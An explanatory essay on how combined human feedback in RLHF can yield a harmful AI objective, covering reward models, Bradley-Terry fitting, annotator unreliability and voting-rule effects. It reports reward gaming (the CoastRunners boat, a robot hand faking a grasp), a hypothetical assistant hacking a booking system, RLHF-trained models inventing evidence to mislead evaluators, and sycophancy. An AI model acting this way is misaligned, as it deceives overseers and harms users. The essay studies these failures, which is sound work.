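# How combined human feedback can give an AI system a harmful objective

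## What an objective is and how a learning system is given one

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT train them partly on human opinion. People look at answers the system has produced and mark the ones they prefer. A second program learns to predict those marks so that it can score any answer, and further training adjusts the assistant until its answers score highly. The score stands in for what the developers want, usually something like a helpful, truthful and harmless assistant. AI safety researchers have long worried about cases where an assistant scores highly without being what the developers wanted. The problem is unusual when the score comes from many people's feedback, because nobody wrote the target down and possibly nobody who contributed to it wanted anything bad.

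The *intended goal* is what the people responsible for a system want it to bring about, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *objective* is the function that training or planning actually maximises. A *proxy* is an objective that developers use in place of the intended goal because the proxy can be measured. An *optimiser* is a process or system that searches for whatever scores highest on an objective. Examples include a training algorithm that adjusts a model a little at a time and a planner that compares possible actions. The intended goal affects the search only to the extent that the objective reflects it.

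### Wiener's warning and the boat race

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described programs that learned to play checkers. Such a program gave numerical weights to things like pieces gained and mobility, then revised the weights based on the games it had won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics that person had not foreseen. Wiener then imagined a machine of the same design in charge of launching missiles. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from a war game, which needs rules for deciding who wins. If those rules differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may choose a strategy that wins under the rules but destroys the country. Wiener also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner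 goes bankrupt because the factory has made bottles that nobody will buy.

Wiener ends these examples by warning that people who set a machine to work for them should make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. Later writers quote this warning. Wiener applied it to machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before the action is complete. By contrast, a factory owner who checks the warehouse every Friday can change the program after one bad week.

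The standard modern illustration comes from CoastRunners, a computer game in which players race boats around a course. Most people would say that the point is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) recounts how researchers at the company assumed that the score would track success in the race, and trained an agent to maximise it by *reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm makes behaviour more likely when a high reward follows it. The agent ended up in an isolated lagoon, where it went round in a wide circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

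Here the intended goal was to finish the race, but the objective was the game score, which was only a proxy for that goal. The optimiser worked well. DeepMind (2020) classes the points as a *shaping reward*, a reward given on the way to a goal to make the goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best overall unless they have a special mathematical form, which roughly guarantees that a loop back to the same position earns no net reward. The CoastRunners points lacked that form, so the boat could gain points by going in a circle.

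This case is easy to overstate. OpenAI called the behaviour harmless and amusing, and wrote that measurable proxies often work well. Anyone who watched the boat briefly could see that something had gone wrong. But the researchers had trusted the score enough to include the game in an internal benchmark, and the agent's behaviour surprised them.

### Why developers turned to learned objectives

One response is to write a better objective by hand, but for many tasks this is surprisingly hard. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an account of joint work with DeepMind, describes how researchers spent two hours writing a reward function to make a simulated robot do a backflip. The function multiplied a backward-roll term by a sum of terms for height, joint movement and backward sliding, with hand-chosen weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. It worked, but the backflip was ungainly.

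The researchers also had a person watch pairs of short video clips and choose the clip that looked more like a backflip. An algorithm fitted a reward function to those choices, trained the robot to maximize it, and selected further pairs for the person to judge where its predictions were least certain. About 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour, produced a more elegant flip than the handwritten formula did. The method could also express goals that a game doesn't score, such as keeping exactly level with the other cars in a racing game instead of passing them.

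People can recognise a backflip, a tactful reply or a clear explanation without being able to define one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason for the move from explicit specification to learned evaluation in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that applies voting theory to AI training. They say that judgments of good behaviour rest on tacit knowledge and subtle trade-offs that are nearly impossible to formalise. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds the more practical point that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

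Human feedback would probably have kept the boat from going in circles. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount might have been enough, since the failure was in plain view. The 2017 experiments produced a worse failure. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping, and the human evaluators approved. The OpenAI team dealt with this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge. Still, without anyone choosing it, the objective in that experiment had become to look like grasping to someone watching through that camera.

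When a system learns its objective, Wiener's question applies to the training data. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that developers of modern AI systems put a purpose into the machine by shaping this data, which determines behaviour only indirectly. Researchers often call the problem of choosing an objective that captures what people want *outer alignment*. It is usually paired with *inner alignment*, the question of how to "robustly aim our AI optimizers at any objective function at all" (markovial, Pace and Dakara, *Outer Alignment*).

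### From prompts to recorded choices

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a *reward model* to predict human judgments and give each output a single score, then train a second model to produce outputs that score highly. OpenAI set the pattern for language models with InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes in unusual detail. The team took GPT-3, a model trained to continue text, and first taught it to imitate answers written by people. This produced the *starting model*, meaning the model before it is trained against the reward model. Five steps follow, and in each one somebody makes a decision that becomes part of the objective.

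Developers begin by choosing prompts, the questions and requests on which people will judge answers. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers who typed them into a test page on OpenAI's website, and annotators wrote some. The customers came off a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees. The team noted that a customer's interests can differ from those of the people who use the customer's product. For example, a business may want a model that maximises time spent on its platform. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts, and the project's data as a whole were more than 96 percent English. A reward model also scores requests unlike any in its training set, but it has to extrapolate to do so.

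Next the model produces candidate answers. InstructGPT's annotators saw between four and nine for each prompt, mostly from the starting model. They could choose only among these answers, all of which might be wrong. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the others shown. Developers also like to collect comparisons on answers from the current version of the model they are training, because models differ in how they phrase answers and what errors they make. The data behind the objective therefore mostly covers the kind of answer one model was giving at one time.

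Then people compare the candidates. An *annotator* is anyone whose ratings or comparisons are used in training, including a user who presses a feedback button. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, choosing those who did well on a screening test. The test measured how well applicants spotted harmful content and how often they agreed with the researchers, so the researchers' own preferences influenced who was chosen.

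The instructions to annotators mattered at least as much. While gathering training data, the InstructGPT team told annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user. For the final evaluation, it told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about". The paper explains that any other training rule would have forced difficult decisions about when a model should refuse, which the team left for later. The developers therefore knew before training began that the training objective differed from the intended goal. The team also told annotators to reward humility about what one knows, and it suspected that this was why the finished model sometimes answered a simple question by claiming that there was no single answer and listing several.

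Pairs of annotators agreed about 73 percent of the time, and most comparisons had only one annotator because of cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating such data like the labels in a mathematical dataset, because annotators make these judgments under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure, and two reasonable people may differ. The format used to record preferences also limits how much information is kept. Some early projects let annotators rate how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale. According to Lambert, the developers then reduced each rating to which of the two answers the annotator preferred before fitting the reward model.

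### From choices to a score

The fourth step turns a pile of choices into a function. Most reward models use the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons. In its original form every item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If we write each strength as exp(r), where r is an ordinary score that may be positive or negative, and divide top and bottom by exp(r(A)), the result is

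P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. As A's score pulls ahead, the probability climbs towards 1.

The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Developers fit it by *maximum likelihood*, adjusting its parameters to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. This is equivalent to minimizing the sum of log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) over all the recorded pairs. A ranking of several answers breaks down into pairs, so an InstructGPT annotator who ranked nine answers supplied 36 comparisons.

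An example with round numbers may help. Suppose 100 annotators compare answers A and B, and 75 of them prefer A. Write d for the score gap r(A) − r(B), and p for the probability that the formula assigns to a preference for A. The log-likelihood of the data is 75 ln p + 25 ln(1 − p), which is greatest when p = 0.75. So 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) has to equal 0.75, which gives exp(−d) = 1/3 and

d = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

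An even split gives a gap of 0, and a 90 to 10 split gives ln 9, about 2.2. If all 100 prefer A, no finite gap is large enough, and the fit keeps improving as the scores move apart until something else in the training stops it. (A real reward model uses the same parameters for every answer it scores, so it will not match each percentage exactly.)

The comparisons determine only the gap between two answers' scores. Scores of 1.1 and 0 fit the 75 to 25 split as well as 101.1 and 100, because adding the same amount to both doesn't change any predicted probability. OpenAI's team had to set the level by convention, and shifted InstructGPT's scores so that the answers written by annotators averaged zero. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that an answer is acceptable. If every candidate answer to a prompt is dangerous, the comparisons will still rank the least bad one highest, without showing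 that all of them are unfit to use.

In the example, twenty-five people preferred B, but the fitted score doesn't record who they were or why they preferred it. Any procedure that turns many people's judgments into one ranking or score applies an *aggregation rule*, whether or not anyone chose the rule deliberately. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in the ideal case, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting method.

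### Training against the score

In the last step, the reward model replaces the human annotators. The model being trained answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats many times, on prompts that no annotator has seen. InstructGPT's dataset for this stage had 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

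Developers normally subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the version that OpenAI's team used, the quantity to maximise is, on average over prompts and answers,

r(answer) − β × ln(new probability of the answer / starting probability of the answer)

If training has made an answer ten times as likely as before, the penalty on it is β × ln 10, or about 2.3β. The developers set β. A small value lets training move the model far from its ordinary behaviour for a slightly higher score. *Optimisation pressure* refers to that distance, and the harm a small error in the score can do depends heavily on it. The team could also repeat the process, collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers and fitting a new reward model to them.

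Developers now seldom rely on a single reward model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of what goes into the rewards for ChatGPT: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. The company also writes that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. Suppose an accurate answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on correctness but 3 points lower on user approval. If correctness has a weight of 1 and user approval a weight of 0.2, the accurate answer gets the higher total reward, because its weighted advantage is 1 and the flattering answer's is 0.6. Raising the weight of user approval to 0.4 increases the flattering answer's advantage to 1.2, so it now gets the higher reward, even though people's judgements of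 the answers haven't changed. Something similar seems to have happened in April 2025, when an update to the GPT-4o model added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward signal.

### Where the feedback comes from in 2025 and 2026

Lambert reports that paid professionals still produce the preference data for the most popular language models, usually through specialist vendors and under long instructions that cover many corner cases. In 2026, a single human comparison cost about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, and even a small contract can cost around $500,000. Both the instructions and the annotators' choices depend on human judgment.

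Users give feedback during ordinary use. They click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or pick one of two answers shown side by side. The makers of image generators such as Midjourney record which picture a customer selects. Some companies train on this data, and others use it only to compare models. Unlike contractors, users aren't screened or given instructions, and they are usually judging an answer to their own question.

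A growing share of feedback comes from AI graders, which are language models that compare or score other models' answers for under a cent per judgment. People still shape this feedback, but less directly. In *constitutional AI*, a method from the AI company Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a language model decides which of two answers fits a given principle better. Other developers give the grader a *rubric*, a list of criteria for the prompt at hand, such as "includes exactly five artifacts". *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a grader assesses each criterion and how the results combine into a single reward. In one template that Lambert reprints, an AI model writes the rubric and gives most criteria a weight from 1 to 5, within limits that a person set. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) derives the criteria from human judgments by having a model propose five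 candidate rubrics for each pair of outputs that people have already compared.

Researchers have not settled whether AI graders make the objective better or worse. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisier than AI feedback but less biased. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit faulty rewards. They argue that with an AI grader, the target is a simplified copy of another model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots.

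Automatic tests involve the least human judgment. A program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution, or whether code passes its tests, and training rewards the answers that pass. Nobody's preferences affect whether 391 is the product of 17 and 23, but people still decide what to test. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* observes that being able to check an answer does not by itself determine what to reward or by how much. Wang and colleagues note that checking only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation. This kind of reinforcement learning uses a growing share of the computing power behind leading models, so an argument about combined human judgments covers only part of their training. The argument applies most directly where there is no answer key, such as in tone, advice, and what to refuse.

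### The argument in seven premises

Wang and colleagues distinguish the score that would perfectly express the intended goal, r*, from the score that training uses, r̃. The objective is misspecified whenever the two scores rank answers differently. A constant difference between them would do no harm, since only the gaps between answers' scores matter, but a different ranking means that training will sometimes prefer the worse answer. The survey's thesis, presented as a hypothesis, is that reducing complex human values to simple scores and then optimising hard against those scores routinely produces such failures.

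When the scores come from many people, the argument that well-meant feedback can give an AI system a harmful objective needs seven premises:

1. Training maximises a score built from recorded judgments. The people themselves are absent while it runs.
2. The records depart from what people value. An annotator may be hurried, misled or working to someone else's instructions, and the form may have no room for what mattered most.
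3. Combining the records adds further error. Even if every record were faithful, one score for everybody has to settle their disagreements somehow.
4. Agreement removes neither fault. A thousand people can make the same mistake, and a unanimous preference between two answers may be a poor guide to a third that nobody has seen.
5. Optimisation enlarges the gap between the score and the intended goal, because the search favours answers that the score overrates.
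6. The result can be seriously harmful. A boat going round in circles is a long way from a catastrophe, so this premise needs evidence of its own.
7. The trained system really does pursue the score. Training selects behaviour that scored well in the past, and a system could come out of it with goals that differ from the score, or with nothing that deserves the name of a goal.

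## What a recorded human judgment measures

When a user clicks thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, the developers get a single mark, which they use in training as evidence of what people value. The click can reflect at least four different things. It may be a passing reaction, such as relief or amusement. It may express a stable preference, one the user would still have next week. It may be a judgment that the answer is correct or well made. Developers would often like to read it as a sign that the answer was good for the user, but the user may not know whether it was.

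Suppose someone with a headache and blurred vision asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor. The chatbot replies, warmly and with complete confidence, that this is eye strain and a night's sleep will cure it. The person actually needs treatment that evening. They click thumbs-up because they feel relieved. They also generally prefer short, plain answers like this one to answers full of caveats, and they believe it is correct, although they can't check. Following the advice could seriously harm them, but their thumbs-up looks the same as one given for a correct answer.

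People trust wrong medical answers, though studies differ on how much. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 patients' questions from an online health service and asked four physicians to grade the answers for accuracy. Lay participants then rated a mixture of doctors' and AI answers without knowing the source. They called 87 percent of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, against 81 percent of the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow one as the other. But the participants were only imagining themselves as patients, and the physicians who graded the answers knew that a machine had written them. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, saw no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors', so some of the "low-accuracy" answers may have been better than their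 label.

The 115 participants in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) were more discerning. They rated 15 short chatbot exchanges and trusted inaccurate advice about two points less than accurate advice on a seven-point scale. Even so, 36 percent thought the inaccurate advice about a headache with disturbed vision was accurate, compared with 27 percent for chest pain and 11 percent for heartburn. The two researchers judged the advice's accuracy themselves, without a clinician. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* recounts the case of a ChatGPT user who was hospitalized with bromism, or bromide poisoning, after following advice on eating less salt.

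### What RLHF assumes about annotators

RLHF depends on more than annotators answering sincerely. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, identify three assumptions behind it: that each person has a preference about the answer they are judging, that the annotation task captures this preference, and that combining the responses recovers the true signal when people disagree. Most critics have challenged the third assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether the responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

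In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave answers that bore little relation to each other. Many seemed to be answering without having an opinion, either to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People also *construct* preferences on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently when they read "90 percent survival rate" than when they read "10 percent mortality rate", though the two phrases convey the same information. People do hold a constructed preference when they report it, but different wording could have produced a different one.

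How much damage this does depends on whether the errors favor one answer. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators have a real view about answers A and B, and 54 of them prefer A. The other 40 have no view and split evenly. A then gets 74 votes to B's 26, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score gap of ln(74/26), or about 1.05. Without the 40 random votes, the gap would have been ln 9, or about 2.2. The reward model still ranks A above B, but it understates the difference, so this comparison counts for less when training weighs it against other rewards. If the 40 had all voted for B because of its wording, A would have won by only 54 votes to 46, a gap of about 0.16. Ten more such annotators would have put B ahead.

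Ghafouri and colleagues measured how stable real annotations are in two public datasets: PRISM, in which people score chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rate how harmful various requests are. They looked for near-identical items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They found that 20 percent of pairs in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is uncertain, because a robustness check in the same paper covers far more pairs and gives about 55 percent.

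In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the same person gave different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. One annotator scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the constructed preferences, an annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like carelessness or confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. These proportions shouldn't be taken as rates for RLHF data in general, because the sample contained only inconsistent ratings. The researchers also sorted the cases by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, which helps explain why they classed every greeting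 as a non-attitude.

The PluriHarms test used three pairs of requests that the researchers judged to ask for the same thing in different words. About 17 percent of the ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points. One annotator scored a pair of requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. But the request with the higher average score included the phrase "ignoring alarms", while the other was about maximising power output, and a reasonable person might find the first more alarming. On a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, 89 percent of annotators were consistent.

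Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects the combined verdict. For each annotator and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they divided the spread of the scores by the spread expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 suggests that the theme made no difference to how the person rated. Most annotators were below 1, so theme did make some difference to their ratings. The more consistent half rated content 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the shift that filtering produces, but if both halves supplied equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

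Filtering also flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6 percent of prompts. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. So the choice of annotators matters, but it is less clear that filtering moves the verdict closer to the truth. A theme contains both mild and serious requests, so an annotator who carefully distinguishes between them will have a wide spread and may look inconsistent by this measure. Ghafouri and colleagues say that whether filtering improves a reward model is an open question.

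They accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality rest on stable preferences, and that someone who chooses A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. The signs of a real preference are that it lasts over time, survives rewording, fits with the person's related attitudes and predicts what the person does. Developers could cheaply check whether preferences last by showing annotators 5 percent of their items twice, which by the paper's estimate would add about $250 to a $5,000 project.

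Having annotators repeat their judgments doesn't catch every fault. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Each can be perfectly consistent while answering a different question from the others. Developers who see their disagreement as a clash of values may build a personalised model for each of them when clearer instructions would have been enough.

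### Judging by appearances

Annotators can also be consistent, agree on what the question means, and still be wrong. In 2017, for example, a simulated robot hand only seemed to grasp an object. The camera angle hid the gap between the hand and the object, so someone who watched the clip ten times would probably have approved it every time. The evaluators had wanted a real grasp from the beginning, and the depth lines that OpenAI added changed only what they could see.

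Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind gave a hypothetical version with higher stakes in a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). A user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up. The thumbs-up accurately reflects what the user saw, but the user did not see how the assistant got the table, which should have decided the rating.

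Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder to spot. In one task, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers used RLHF to train two versions of the model, one with a general reward model fitted to people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and one with a reward model fitted to judgments of this kind of argument. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had the passage and three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

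Approval rose after RLHF in all three set-ups, while correctness hardly changed.

| Set-up | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

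The trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

Later work has undercut much of this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran part of the experiment. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 87 percent of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the passages. Training under those conditions can teach a model to sound right but not to be right. When Chandna's team supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance,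 though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but perhaps not all of the original result. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators also work with limited information.

Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but the experiment no longer supports the claim that an ordinary, competently built RLHF pipeline has this effect.

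The figures from before RLHF matter more for the validity of human judgments, and the faults in the training runs barely affect them. Evaluators approved more than 40 percent of the starting model's wrong answers. They had incentives to be accurate, but a passage averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than most people can read in three minutes. In the programming task, evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with a quick check, whether the program passed the two easiest tests (0.59), than with correctness, measured by whether it passed the full set (0.49).

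### Confidence, length and style

Someone who can't check an answer will look for other signs of quality. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had one group of annotators score answers for overall quality and another group mark specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers then used hidden instructions to tell the models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and carefully checked some of the answers themselves. Annotators missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive. Cautious answers contained fewer errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter, but annotators thought they contained more. The study used models from 2023, and Denecke and Gabarron's participants barely responded to tone, though they tended to find the chatbot confident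 however it phrased its advice.

These biases are in people, but a reward model can add its own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, three people to a pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models.

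The reward models' preference for lists mostly reflected human preference. When only one of two answers in their training data had a list, people had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15 percent of cases for lists, compared with more than half for jargon and vagueness. Across all five features, exaggerating a feature had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a clear positive correlation with the reward models' choices (+0.36). The human figures come from small groups and are noisy, but noise is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

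Part of this amplification would occur even if nothing went wrong in training. In the same data, when one answer had more jargon than the other, people chose it 54.4 percent of the time. If the answers differed in nothing else, a Bradley-Terry fit would score the one with more jargon higher by ln(54.4/45.6), or about 0.18. People would still choose the plainer answer almost half the time, but the reward model would rank it lower in every such pair because its scores are fixed.

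Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the added bias by training the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was labeled as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell by about 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. For lists it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent, because the method trained the models against a preference that people really had.

### Which comparisons are reliable

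Defenders of human feedback can fairly reply that most of these cases are hard, and that many comparisons are as easy as picking the better backflip. Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different prompt, and annotators rated them below the proper answer more than 97 percent of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between annotators was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors.

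The reply holds when the relevant quality is visible in the answer, takes little time to check, and is understood the same way by all annotators. Examples include whether an answer is on topic, follows the requested format, repeats itself or refuses without reason. The reply also holds for which of two jokes a user prefers, because developers want to know the user's taste. It fails for facts that take research to verify, code whose faults appear only in unusual conditions, and advice whose effects come later. On contested questions of harm, annotators may read carefully and still have no settled view to report.

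Easy comparisons also become less common as models improve. In Hosking and colleagues' data, harmful content and bad grammar each appeared in less than 1 percent of answers, too rarely to affect the overall scores. Once both answers in a comparison are fluent, polite and on topic, the remaining differences are increasingly in whether they are true, which annotators judge badly, and in how confident they sound.

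## What happens when many judgments are combined into one score

Suppose every annotator has a settled view, understands the question, can check the answers and reports honestly. The score can still be wrong because of how the fitting procedure combines their judgments.

### The voting rule inside Bradley-Terry fitting

RLHF combines judgments using roughly the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it. For pairwise comparisons, the equivalent is an answer's average win rate, which is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen rival. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks answers by their Borda counts.

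Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Fitting looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Raising A's score raises the predicted chance that A wins each of its comparisons. This improves the fit as long as A's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, is below its actual win rate. At the best fit the two must therefore be equal for every answer:

average over rivals z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(z)))) = Borda count of A

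When the other answers' scores are fixed at their fitted values, the left-hand side increases with A's score. It is the same function for every answer if an answer's comparison with itself counts as a tie, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

The theorem assumes that there are enough comparisons to reveal the true win rate of every pair, that every answer is compared with answers drawn from the same pool, and that the reward model can give each answer any score without affecting the others. A best fit with finite scores must also exist, which Siththaranjan's team guaranteed by adding a small penalty on large scores. In practice, comparisons are sparse and a reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so its ranking only approximates the Borda order.

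### How a third option can change the winner

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which five people rank three colours. Two of them rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. A colour earns two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for third. Red wins with 7 points, against 6 for blue and 2 for green, even though a majority ranked blue first.

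Bradley-Terry fitting also makes red the winner. Fitted to all fifteen pairwise choices, it scores red about 0.3 above blue, which predicts that 58 percent of people prefer red to blue, when only 40 percent do. The error arises because red beats green five to nothing while blue beats green only three to two, and each colour gets a single score based on all its comparisons.

Red isn't obviously the wrong choice, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that rewards broad acceptability, which can be a virtue when people have to live with the same decision. Critics usually object that Borda favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

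Green's influence is harder to defend. If red and blue were the only options, blue would win by three to two. Adding green puts red ahead of blue, even though nobody's opinion of either has changed. In RLHF, the options are whatever answers a model happened to produce for the annotators, so an answer nobody wants can affect which of two others ranks higher.

Reducing the choices on each pair to a majority verdict before fitting can also change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects do this and treat the minority choices as noise. The fit then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. Blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so blue comes first.

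The three people who prefer blue could also change the result by lying. If they moved red from second place to last, blue would still have 6 points, but green would have 5 and red only 4. As Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, annotators whose feedback shapes a model may have a reason to misreport what they think.

Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. Suppose the list contains four almost identical shades of blue instead of one, and people's choices between the shades split evenly. Red's average win rate falls from 70 percent to 52 percent, because four of its five rivals are now blues, each of which beats it by three to two. Each blue wins 54 percent on average, so adding more versions of blue has put it ahead of red.

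Language models often generate such duplicates because they tend to produce a few main answers in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and others, who weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Paraphrases then share a weight, so adding another one hardly changes the scores. But somebody has to choose the measure of closeness, and with a poor one, two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" may count as near-duplicates.

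### How much people care

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much difference it makes to them. Suppose answer A leaves 60 percent of users better off than answer B by 0.1 and the other 40 percent worse off by 0.9, on a scale where 1 is the largest difference an answer can make. On average, A leaves users 0.3 worse off, since 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.3. But if all users choose the answer that is better for them, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons, and the score fitted to those comparisons is higher for A than for B by ln(60/40), or about 0.4.

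Now suppose that 60 percent gain 0.9 from A and 40 percent lose 0.1. A leaves users 0.5 better off on average, but the comparisons are the same as before. We couldn't tell the two populations apart by asking a million more people the same question. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no method that uses only such data and gives each answer a definite score can always rank answers by average benefit.

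Their hypothetical example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers, most of whom come from high-income families, whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly benefits the wealthier students, but the poorer ones may never learn how they could afford college. The example shows that combining feedback can cause this error even when no student has made a mistake or wished anyone harm, and the majority's preference is reasonable for the majority.

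Comparisons often do better than this. The same researchers proved that, except for some unusual distributions, the fitted order matches the order of average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Disagreement then behaves like ordinary noise. The Pell Grant case violates this condition because the information matters enormously to some students and hardly at all to others.

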